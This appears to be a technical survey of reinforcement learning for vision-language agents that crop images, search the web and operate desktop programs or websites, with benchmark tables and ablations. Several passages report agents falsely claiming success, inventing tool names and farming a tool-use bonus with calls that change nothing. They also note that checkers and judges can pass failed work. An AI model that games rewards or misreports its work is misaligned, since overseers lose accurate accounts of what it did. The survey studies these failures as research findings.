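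| Reinforcement learning questions | MMSearch | HR-MMSearch | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, cold start only | 53.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 |
| Search | 55.0 | 36.8 | 82.7 |
| Visual detail | 54.1 | 33.1 | 85.2 |
| Both | 59.1 | 38.5 | 83.8 |

Their figures show that training only on visual detail brought small gains on both search tests, although their text reports a major drop. Training on the mixture still did best on search. DeepEyesV2, which combines code with search, lost some search ability when reinforcement learning left search out, so the effect seems to vary between training recipes.

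The larger versions of SenseNova-MARS start from Qwen3-VL and skip the cold start, because that model already uses tools well. Reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's average on seven search tests from 53.8% to 69.7%. In this January 2026 comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.1% with the same tools.

Another approach separates the choice of tool from the answer. In *VisualToolAgent* (2025), Huang, Ji and colleagues train an agent, VisTA, that only selects tools from a library. A separate, frozen model answers the question using the tools' output. Training with GRPO reinforces the selections that lead to good answers, so the agent can learn which chart reader or diagram parser suits that model without anyone labelling the right tool. But this training does not improve how the answering model interprets the tools' output.

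Such methods are difficult to compare when each laboratory builds its own tools and programs for running them. VISTA-Gym, from Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), is a shared training environment with seven kinds of visual reasoning task from 13 datasets and one interface for all the tools. They report that VISTA-R1, an 8B model they trained in it, scores 9.5 to 18.7 percentage points higher than comparable models of similar size across 11 tests. Because the comparison is between finished models, these gains combine the effects of the environment, the training data and the algorithm.

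### Success as a state of the program

On a computer, the natural test of success is whether the program ended up in the right state. If the task is to put 100 in cell A1 of a spreadsheet, a checker can open the saved file and read the cell. The result then doesn't depend on the agent's final message, which is often wrong. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, an 8B agent wrongly reported success on 21.7% of tasks, and a version that does not reason before acting wrongly reported it on 33.0%.

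NVIDIA (2026) uses a check of this kind in a tutorial on training its model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The agent works in a small web application for a customer support desk. In one task, it has to look up a company, file a request about its unresolved billing problem, with the right contact person and Normal priority, and check that the application saved it. A verifier program then checks the outcome. The application contains invented customers, such as "Example 040 Cedar Company", so developers can create many similar tasks and know the correct final state for each.

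NVIDIA reports that training with GRPO raised success from 50% to 85% (10 to 17 tasks) on 20 tasks not used in training. Seven tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If training had made no difference and changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way less than 2% of the time.

In one task, the original model found the right customer and entered the right details, but saved the request with Normal priority instead of Urgent. The trained model set the priority first. A program that compares the saved priority with the required one always catches this mistake, whereas a judge reading the agent's account could easily miss it, because most of the form was correct and the request was saved.

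The test tasks come from the same workflow as the training tasks, so the result shows that the model learned this workflow, not that it became better at using computers in general. The model still failed three of the 20 tasks. A state checker also covers only what its developers thought to include. If it reads the new request but not the rest of the database, an agent could accidentally change another customer's record and still pass.

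### To click or to call a tool

In many programs, an agent can either look at a screenshot and click, or send a command through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. To fill cell A1 of a spreadsheet, it can click the cell and type, or make one call with the cell and the value as arguments. Clicking works in almost any program, but each screenshot uses many tokens, and a click can miss. MCP calls are precise but exist only for some actions.

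Fan and colleagues let two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B make one tool call or perform one screen action at each step. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before each action, while the Instruct version acts more directly. The researchers tested both on 309 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as spreadsheets, text editors and media players. At each step, a text search selected up to 18 of the 120 tools that seemed relevant.

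| Version | Screen actions only | Screen actions and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Instruct | 25.4 | 19.5 |

After receiving the same tools, one version improved and the other got worse. The Instruct version ignored the spreadsheet tools, sometimes invented tool names and often declared success too early. Fan and colleagues attribute the different results to how each version makes decisions about tools, but they caution that the versions differ in more than their written reasoning.

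Calling tools can explain only part of the Thinking version's 4.0-point gain. Neither version ever called a tool in GIMP, Thunderbird, VLC or Chrome, yet the Thinking version's accuracy rose in all four. The scores for each program imply that it had 62 more successes over five runs, 28 of them in these four programs. About half of the Instruct version's loss also came from these programs. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and ordinary variation between runs. The net gain in programs where the model did call tools accounts for about 2.2 of the 4.0 points.

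The Thinking version also rarely used the tools it had. At least one useful tool was available for 230 of the 309 tasks, but the model called a tool on only 55. In VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had a useful tool, and the model made no calls at all.

In the text editor Writer, the Thinking version succeeded on 42% of the tasks where it called a tool and 82% of those where it didn't. It may have called tools mainly on harder tasks, but Fan and colleagues also found calls with wrong arguments.

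### A bonus for each new call

Could training close this gap? Fan and colleagues trained the Thinking version with GRPO and added a tool bonus. Each step $t$ of an attempt gets the advantage

$$\hat A_t=\frac1T\cdot\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}+0.1\,b_t.$$

Dividing by the number of steps $T$ gives a long attempt the same total weight as a short one. The bonus $b_t$ is 1 if the step contains a tool call that meets three conditions, and 0 otherwise:

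- The call ran without an error.
- The tool can change something, so merely reading a cell earns nothing.
- The agent has not already called the same tool with the same arguments in this attempt.

The last two conditions prevent farming, which means collecting a bonus repeatedly without making progress. An agent cannot earn more by setting cell A1 to 100 ten times or by reading the whole spreadsheet cell by cell.

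The bonus comes after normalisation because it would otherwise almost disappear. Inside $R$, the averaging and division would shrink it to about 0.0001 per step. Outside, it is larger than the signal from success. If three of eight attempts succeed, and we ignore the small penalties for length, a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and a failed one −0.77. With 20 steps each, the values per step are:

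| Step | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Screen action | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| New tool call | +0.16 | +0.06 |

A new tool call therefore becomes more likely even in a failed attempt. Ten different calls in such an attempt would add 1.0, more than offsetting the −0.77 for failing. Unlike the conditional bonus in DeepEyes, this one does not depend on success, so it can encourage calls on tasks that the agent cannot yet solve.

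Under these conditions, an agent can still earn the bonus again by slightly changing the arguments. It can also earn the bonus with a call that runs but changes nothing, such as a search-and-replace whose pattern matches no text, because the bonus only requires a tool that can change the file.

Fan and colleagues also found that a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model's probabilities, outweighed the bonus and cancelled its effect. They instead measured drift from the model that had produced the current rollouts.

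### More calls, the same accuracy

The bonus raised the tool-use rate on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 in only 23 training steps. The rate also rose, from 0.02 to 0.29, when the model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the change.

Tool use rose tenfold, but accuracy showed no matching improvement. None of the 48 tasks kept out of training went from failure to lasting success. Seven of these were spreadsheet tasks with a suitable tool, and accuracy on them stayed at its starting level. Seven tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and Fan and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

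The records of individual calls show why. Between 98% and 100% of calls ran without an error, but no call to a tool with complicated arguments achieved its purpose. All 23 search-and-replace calls with text patterns failed, as did all 16 calls to convert a file's format. The tool server made this worse by returning a success message even when a call had no effect, which gave the agent reason to believe the task was finished.

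Fan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate calls from its better attempts and, separately, added documentation for the tools to the prompt. Both methods also increased tool use without changing accuracy. They conclude that the model has not learned what the tools' arguments mean, and they propose supervised training on checked traces from stronger models. The case for a cold start in DeepEyesV2 was similar, since that model also could not practise a skill it almost never performed correctly.

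Without the bonus, reinforcement learning on success alone raised accuracy on the training tasks but did not improve it on the held-out tasks either. Fan and colleagues varied the learning rate, the normalisation and the number of steps but found no setting that helped. An attempt can contain 50 actions but returns a single success or failure, so most actions get little useful credit, and the methods for crediting single calls only partly solve this problem. NVIDIA's much better result does not contradict this, because NVIDIA's held-out tasks repeat one workflow, while those used by Fan and colleagues cover eight programs.

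### Live websites and a judge

A developer who controls an application can inspect its database to check whether a task was completed. That is impossible on someone else's website, so training on live sites usually depends on a judge that looks at the record of the attempt.

MolmoWeb 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), works this way. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a family of visual web agents for long browsing tasks, with model weights and training data for three sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Ai2 fine-tuned the first MolmoWeb on human demonstrations and automatically generated browsing sessions, without reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*.

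Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of Ai2's announcement, credits the new version's improvement to reinforcement learning on real websites. The agent attempts tasks by itself, and a judge model scores each complete attempt in a single call. This takes little compute, but the judge has to find a mistake anywhere in a long record. In *OSReward*, judges of computer tasks accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones, so there is a particular risk that this judge will reward failed attempts.

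The summary gives these results for the 27B model, alongside figures for two other models:

| Test | MolmoWeb 2, 27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys | 46.0 | – | 44.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 75.3 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| WebVoyager | 94.2 | 95.4 | – |

The figures come from Ai2. Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among Anthropic's newest models. The 4B version of MolmoWeb 2 reached 60.3% on Online-Mind2Web, where a model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the results. There is little room left for improvement on WebVoyager but much more on Odysseys, where the largest model completes fewer than half of the long browsing tasks perfectly.

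The largest model in the first family had 8 billion parameters, so comparing the two families would mix the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of model size. The better comparison is of a single MolmoWeb 2 model before and after reinforcement learning.

Unlike a model that only answers visual questions, an agent on a live site can also do harm by sending a message or buying something. Le Fil IA reports that the 27B model refused 95.5% of the harmful requests in the WebTailBench-Refusals test. The test doesn't cover accidents during ordinary tasks.

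### Waiting for slow rollouts

An agent using a computer has to wait after every action for a page to load or a program to respond, and expensive graphics processors may sit idle in the meantime. A text model can solve a mathematics problem without these waits because all the computation can run on the graphics processor.

Training involves a lot of interaction. In each training step, Fan and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of 74 tasks, or 592 attempts with up to 50 actions each. They used 96 virtual machines in parallel, with each running about six attempts. They had kept only tasks that the starting model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

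Attempts also differ in length. If eight attempts run on eight machines, and seven take two minutes while one takes ten, a system that waits for all of them leaves the machines idle for an average of 70% of the time. An asynchronous system avoids this by starting a new attempt as soon as a machine is free, while other machines update the model's parameters. Le Fil IA reports that an asynchronous set-up made each training step for MolmoWeb 2 about three times faster.

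The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model. The ratio $\rho_t$ of new to old probabilities partly corrects for this, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two versions differ more. Very old rollouts also contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make.

If a search service times out in three of eight rollouts, those three will probably earn less reward. GRPO will then discourage whatever the model did in them, even if one of them had the best query of the eight. Retrying the request helps, as does leaving the affected rollouts out of the update.

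Storing results in advance is another way to avoid delays. Chng and colleagues retrieved the image search results for every training question before training began, which saved time and fees. They could do this because the image search takes a known picture as its input. Text queries are harder to prepare for because the model writes new ones in every rollout. Chng and colleagues therefore ran text searches live and had a 32B language model summarise the top five results, so that long web pages would not fill the agent's input.

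### Screenshots that fill the context

In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, one screenshot takes up about 2,000 tokens. If an agent kept every screenshot, its input at the last step of a 50-step attempt would include about 100,000 tokens of screenshots. Counting repeats, the model would read 1,275 screenshots over the attempt, or about 2.5 million tokens.

The usual remedy is to keep only the latest screenshots and a short text record of all earlier steps. If the agent kept the last four screenshots, the same attempt would require reading 194 screenshots, or about 390,000 tokens. The agent can no longer see older screens, so it depends on what it wrote about them.

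Fan and colleagues tested two further reductions. One keeps only two screenshots. The other removes the screenshot that follows a successful tool call, because the tool has already returned its result as text.

| Screenshots kept | Removed after a successful call | Accuracy | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 34.5 | 337,000 |
| 4 | Yes | 32.3 | 342,000 |
| 2 | No | 30.6 | 226,000 |
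| 2 | Yes | 30.6 | 220,000 |

Keeping two screenshots saved about a third of the input but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing screenshots after successful calls saved almost nothing, and with four screenshots it slightly increased the total because the attempts became longer. Removing them also discards useful evidence. If a search-and-replace changes nothing but the server returns a success message, the next screenshot may be the only sign of failure.

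The lost accuracy might reflect missing information, or the model might not have learned to work with fewer pictures. Fan and colleagues tested this by training the model with both reductions, using the success reward without the tool bonus. After 40 training steps it scored 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for the untrained model with four screenshots, and used 53% as many input tokens.

Most of that gain came from tasks in the training set, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 72.9%. On the other 235 tasks, the difference was only 0.8 points and not significant. So the training made an agent that uses fewer tokens about as accurate on new tasks as the one that uses more. A model trained with all four screenshots reached 41.0% after 30 steps, using about 1.6 times as many tokens in total.

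Before training, Fan and colleagues also set a target that the compressed agent should gain at least 15 points more than the same model tested with full screenshots on the 13 tasks that the reductions had hurt most. The largest difference was 12.8 points, and they report missing the target.

### Websites that change

A live website can change from one day to the next. A shop may sell out of the product that a task requires, or a redesign may move the button that the agent has learned to click. The same sequence of actions then receives a different reward, and a later test no longer measures quite the same task. However, live sites give the agent practice with pop-ups, delays and unfamiliar layouts, which a test application like the one at NVIDIA may lack.

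The best evidence on whether a copy of the web can replace the real one comes from agents that search for text. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents whose rollouts often require hundreds of searches. On the live web, request limits meant that adding processors eventually stopped speeding up training, so they built a local collection of documents with its own search engine. They had an agent write questions and answer checks based on these documents, and they added web pages that a model was likely to search for.

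| | Live web | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for search, per rollout | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Cost of search requests | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4 | 38.2 |

The model trained on the copy did at least as well as the one trained on the real web, even when tested on the real web. The untrained model scored 27.5%.

A search engine is much easier to copy than a website that an agent has to operate. The copy only has to return documents for a query, while a copy of an airline's booking page has to respond correctly to every click, remember what the agent entered and reject invalid dates. The result from Chen and colleagues is therefore encouraging for agents that combine image crops with web search, but it does not show that agents trained on simulated screens would do equally well on real ones.

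## How much of the improvement comes from the tools?

A model that scores higher on a benchmark after training with a crop tool may have learned to crop well, but it may also have learned to read the whole picture more carefully or to reason better, which would help even without the tool. DeepEyes's text-only run, for example, gained 17 points on V* without any tool.

Researchers can separate these effects by testing the same model twice, once with instructions that mention no tool (tool-free accuracy) and once with the option to call the tool (tool-available accuracy).

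### Two tests at every checkpoint

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (ICML 2026) tracks both scores through training. The researchers trained two models with GRPO on 14,745 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not been trained to use a crop tool before, while Qwen3-VL-8B had learned to use one before its release. The researchers froze the visual encoders, so the models' perception could improve only through better use of the same visual tokens.

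They tested 21 checkpoints of each model, including the starting one, on V*, both versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe, a visual search test from the developers of Mini-o3. The table gives the average scores, with differences calculated before rounding.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
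| Tool-available accuracy | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Difference | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.3 | +4.9 |

During training, Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points with the tool available and by 15.0 points without it. Of the 8.4-point difference, 6.4 points only made up for the accuracy the starting model lost when it had the tool. Qwen3-VL improved by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 without it, so the tool became less valuable to it.

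The researchers summarise the whole course of training in one number. Let $f(t)$ be the change in tool-free accuracy since the start, and $\Delta(t)$ the change in the difference between the two accuracies. The tool's share of the total change is

$$S=\frac{\int|\Delta(t)|\,dt}{\int|f(t)|\,dt+\int|\Delta(t)|\,dt}.$$

The tools account for 30% of the improvement in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 20–41% and 10–31%. The researchers conclude that more than 70% of the learning was improvement in the model itself.

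The formula treats positive and negative changes the same. For Qwen3-VL, the 22% measures a decline in the tool's advantage, so it is not a share of the improvement. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that over 70% of the gains came from the model's own capability rather than tool use, which is a fair reading for Qwen2.5-VL but not for Qwen3-VL.

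### Four ways a tool can change the result

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool and 64 with it. The net gain of four can hide many more changes in both directions:

| Without the tool | With the tool available | Questions | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right, after a call | 8 | Call gain |
| Wrong | Right, without a call | 2 | Schema gain |
| Right | Wrong, after a call | 5 | Call harm |
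| Right | Wrong, without a call | 1 | Schema harm |

The schema, which is the description of the tool in the model's instructions, can affect an answer even if the model never calls the tool. The net gain is $8+2-5-1=4$.

Each term is a product of three factors. In the example, the model fails 40 questions without the tool. If it calls the tool on 20 of these and gets 8 of them right, the call gain is

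$$0.40\times0.50\times0.40=0.08.$$

If the model later learns to answer half of the 40 questions without the tool, and the other two factors stay the same, the call gain falls to 0.04. The model uses the tool as well as before but has fewer failures to fix. The researchers therefore look at the last factor, the share of calls that succeed, to learn whether tool use has improved.

An answer can also change because the instructions changed. The researchers warn that schema gain is not a pure effect of the tool's description. Gains after a tool call need the same caution, because a model that gives different answers on different attempts may happen to give the right one after a useless crop. Training that makes answers more consistent would reduce both accidental gains and accidental harms, and in both models total gains and total harms fell late in training.

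### Less harm, but little progress on hard failures

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that led to a right answer, on questions failed without the tool | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Calls that led to a wrong answer, on questions answered correctly without it | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

The reductions in harm are much larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the changes in the first row are not. The researchers conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool rather than to use it well.

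The first row is hard to interpret because the questions that a model still fails late in training are harder than those it fails at the start. The researchers therefore also tracked the questions that each model had failed at the start. Tool calls on these questions succeeded much more often as training went on, but improved little on those that the model still could not answer without the tool. The overall rise probably includes many questions that the model had learned to answer from the whole picture.

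Training the models without any tool led to nearly the same final tool-free accuracy as training with one. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Practice with the tool therefore did not cause the tool-free improvement.

After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL rarely called it when it became available. Qwen3-VL still called it, and its calls became less harmful in much the same way as during training with the tool. Practice with the tool may therefore not have been necessary to make Qwen3-VL's calls less harmful.

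### Failures and successes checked by hand

To find out why some failures persisted, the researchers took three of the tests and collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of these wrong. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them and called it at least once on the other 99. Two of the researchers examined all 99 and a random sample of 100 from the 271.

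| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| No call, but the model should have made one | 82 of 100 |
| No call, and not clearly a missed opportunity | 18 of 100 |
| Wrong crop | 52 of 99 |
| Right crop, wrong answer | 37 of 99 |
| Right crop, but the target was still too small or unclear | 10 of 99 |

If the sample is representative, the model missed an opportunity to use a tool on about 222 of the 370 questions, or 60%. More tool calls would not fix all of these, since the model often chose the wrong region or misread the right one.

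The researchers then examined the 269 cases in which one of the two trained models failed a question without the tool but answered it correctly after a call. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the crop had been useful, and it counted as useful only if the human and AI verdicts were both positive. The crop met that standard in 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 successes (63%) and 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 (93%). However, the raters could see the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and a useful-looking crop doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

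### How much is the tool worth?

The tool's share of the improvement from training is a poor measure of how much the tool helps. Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 70% to 80% with it. The tool adds 20 points both before and after training, so it accounts for none of the 10-point improvement.

Qwen3-VL is a milder case. Before this training, it already scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it. That 8.2-point advantage came from its earlier training, which the study did not examine. The advantage varied widely between tests. The tool raised accuracy from 23.5% to 37.7% on the medium part of VisualProbe, but only from 71.0% to 72.4% on HR-Bench 8K.

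Someone deciding whether to include a tool would compare a model trained and tested without it to one trained and tested with it. The score rises from 64.4% without the tool to 65.4% with it for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 67.8% to 74.2% for Qwen3-VL. The 6.4-point gain for Qwen3-VL is substantial, but the 1-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL is too small to rely on, because the paper's final scores for the same model differ by up to about a point between tables.

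The conclusion about mastery also depends on the training recipe. Qwen2.5-VL had no cold start, so it had to discover good crops using only a reward for correct answers. Pixel Reasoner did better when its training began with traces and corrections than when it didn't. Knowing when to ignore a bad crop is also part of using a tool well, although the researchers describe the fall in harm as coexistence.

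### Choosing a fair comparison

A poorly designed baseline without tools can make a tool look far more useful than it is. In one check, the researchers showed the untrained models the tool's description but did not let them use it. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. Measured against that lower score, the tool would seem to raise Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 21 points instead of 8.

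The opposite mistake is to compare a trained model only with an untrained one that has the tool. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 tool traces. In both training and testing, one version received its crops as usual, while the other received only a short note saying that the image had been skipped. The averages below cover their six main tests, which include V* and HR-Bench.

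| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with tool | 60.8 |
| Trained with crops | 69.8 |
| Trained without seeing crops | 71.2 |
| Untrained, direct answer | 73.9 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the text of the tool call, which names the target and its location, and that the cropped image the tool returns is redundant. But both trained models did worse than the untrained model answering directly. The experiment therefore shows that this training did not teach the model to benefit from crops, but it does not show that crops cannot help.

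A model trained on the same questions without a tool makes a better comparison. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* includes several pairs of models trained with and without the tool, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its contrastive reward favours correct rollouts in which the text after the crop is more probable given that crop than given another region nearby. The table shows average accuracy on V*, both versions of HR-Bench, and MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of large real-world images.

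| Training | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 13.2 |
| No tool | 72.6 | – |
| Tool, with a DeepEyes-style bonus | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Tool, with the contrastive reward | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| No tool, then harder questions | 71.8 | – |
| Contrastive reward, then harder questions | 74.0 | 77.1 |

Training without a tool gained 15.0 points, about 80% of Mini-o3's 18.6-point lead over the untrained model. The paper therefore attributes 80% of earlier improvements to optimising the model for this kind of task, but Mini-o3 was trained on different data. With the same training questions, using the tool in both training and testing added 2.8 points in the first stage and 5.2 after training on the harder questions, on which the model without a tool made no further progress.

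The models trained with a tool also did slightly better without it than the model trained without one. In two other model families, InternVL and Gemma, every tool-trained model was less accurate without its tool than the model trained without one. Testing a single model with and without its tool would therefore overstate the tool's benefit in those families, because tool training had lowered the model's score without the tool.

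### When a crop really helps

The same paper describes a synthetic test in which zooming should matter. Each picture is a grid of photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model has to say which is in a numbered cell, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

On grids of 16 by 16 cells, the model trained with a DeepEyes-style bonus scored 56.3% without the tool and 75.3% with it. The model trained without a tool scored 58.5%. Pixel Reasoner gained nothing from its tool on these grids, scoring 57.5% without it and 55.0% with it.

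The difference comes largely from where the models cropped. On grids with more than one cell, Pixel Reasoner's last crop covered an average of 14% of the target, compared with 90% for the model trained with the bonus. Across eight models, the share of the target inside the crop correlated with accuracy (r = 0.93). But when the grid had just one cell and there was nothing to search for, the tool lowered the bonus-trained model's accuracy from 85.5% to 79.0%.

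Results on ordinary tests vary just as much. Wang, Peng and colleagues, who found a difference of 0 to 6.9 points on V*, also compared accuracy with and without tools available on four other benchmarks. The table shows the differences in points.

| Model | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
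| Thyme | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Mini-o3 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |

DeepEyes gains nothing from its tool on any of these tests, while Mini-o3 gains on all of them. Mini-o3's largest gain is on VisualProbe, and its training data included VisualProbe's training questions, which are separate from the test questions.

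Wang, Peng and colleagues also found that the gain on V* was concentrated in a minority of rollouts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 21% of rollouts in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time contributed 7.6 points, and the rest slightly lowered the total. This concentration is partly a result of how they defined a helpful crop, which had to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the alternatives.

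### Can practice with a tool help after the model stops using it?

Tool-free accuracy can include skills that a model learned by using tools. In the ICML study, training without a tool led to the same tool-free accuracy as training with one, which suggests that this effect was small. *Diversity Over Frequency* found evidence of a larger effect after further training Mini-o3 on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three dimensions.

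Other runs added an entropy term, which encourages the model to keep its outputs varied, to the ordinary setup described earlier. With the tool allowed, accuracy rose to 62.9%, although by the end the model called the tool in only about 3% of rollouts. With the tool banned, the same method reached 57.8%. Access to the tool during training therefore seems to have added about five percentage points, even though testing the finished model with and without the tool would probably show almost no difference.

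With the entropy term, boxes from different attempts at the same question had an average overlap of 0.49, compared with 0.55 without it, which fits the earlier explanation that varied attempts help. A bonus for tool use raised the call rate to 100%, but the boxes remained just as similar and accuracy reached only 59.9%. The two entropy results are each run's best score during training. This favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates, so the true difference may be smaller. Mini-o3 could also crop already, so its early calls may have been more useful for learning than those of an untrained Qwen2.5-VL.

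### Training on questions where the tool matters

Developers can also run the paired test on individual questions before training. Mao and colleagues did this to set their tool bonus for each question. The model first attempted each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts with the option of using tools. They assigned the largest bonus to questions where at least two of those eight attempts were right with a tool call and at most one was right without a call. Of the 24,921 questions in the final set, 8,460 met this standard.

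Under this rule, a tool can appear necessary when the model only calls it out of habit. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and always calls a tool that makes no difference. If the question passes the first stage, there is an 89% chance that at least two attempts with a tool call will be correct. There can't be any correct attempts without a call, because the model always makes one, so the question would then receive the largest bonus. Comparing the success rates in the two stages directly would avoid this.

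Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, respond directly to the ICML study. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B three tools: a text reader, a chart parser and an object detector that crops what it finds. To sort the training questions, they stopped the model partway through its reasoning and had it continue four times with a tool's result and four times without. If the result raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled the question repairable. If the result lowered the rate by that much and no other tool helped, they labelled the question harmful.

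Training then concentrated on these two kinds of question and rewarded only correct answers. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the net gain from the tools rose from −2.8 points after the cold start to +4.4, compared with +0.6 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Call harm fell, as in the ICML study, but unlike in that study, call gain also rose. On the mathematics test MathVision, where a better view rarely solves the problem, the net gain stayed near zero.

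The starting mixture for reinforcement learning had to include the harmful questions. When Cui and colleagues left them out, the model called tools on 83% of questions and the net gain fell to −3.5 points.

The results show that a model can learn to correct more of its failures with tools, but most of the improvement still comes from the model itself. The trained model scores 88.3% on OCRBench, compared with 69.7% for the starting model. If the net gain of 4.4 points from tools comes from the same evaluation, the trained model would score about 83.9% without them, keeping about 14 of the 18.6 points of improvement.

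Training may do less to replace search than to replace cropping. A crop shows part of a picture the model has already seen, though perhaps at lower resolution, so training can make cropping less necessary. But practice at reading pictures cannot teach a model about events that happened after its training. This may be why accuracy on MMSearch fell by 14 points when GRPO made Kang and colleagues' 4B model search less often.

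Code can also help a finished model a lot. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scores about 20 points higher on BabyVision with code than without it. To find out how much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, developers would need to run the same test, with and without code, on the model from before that stage.
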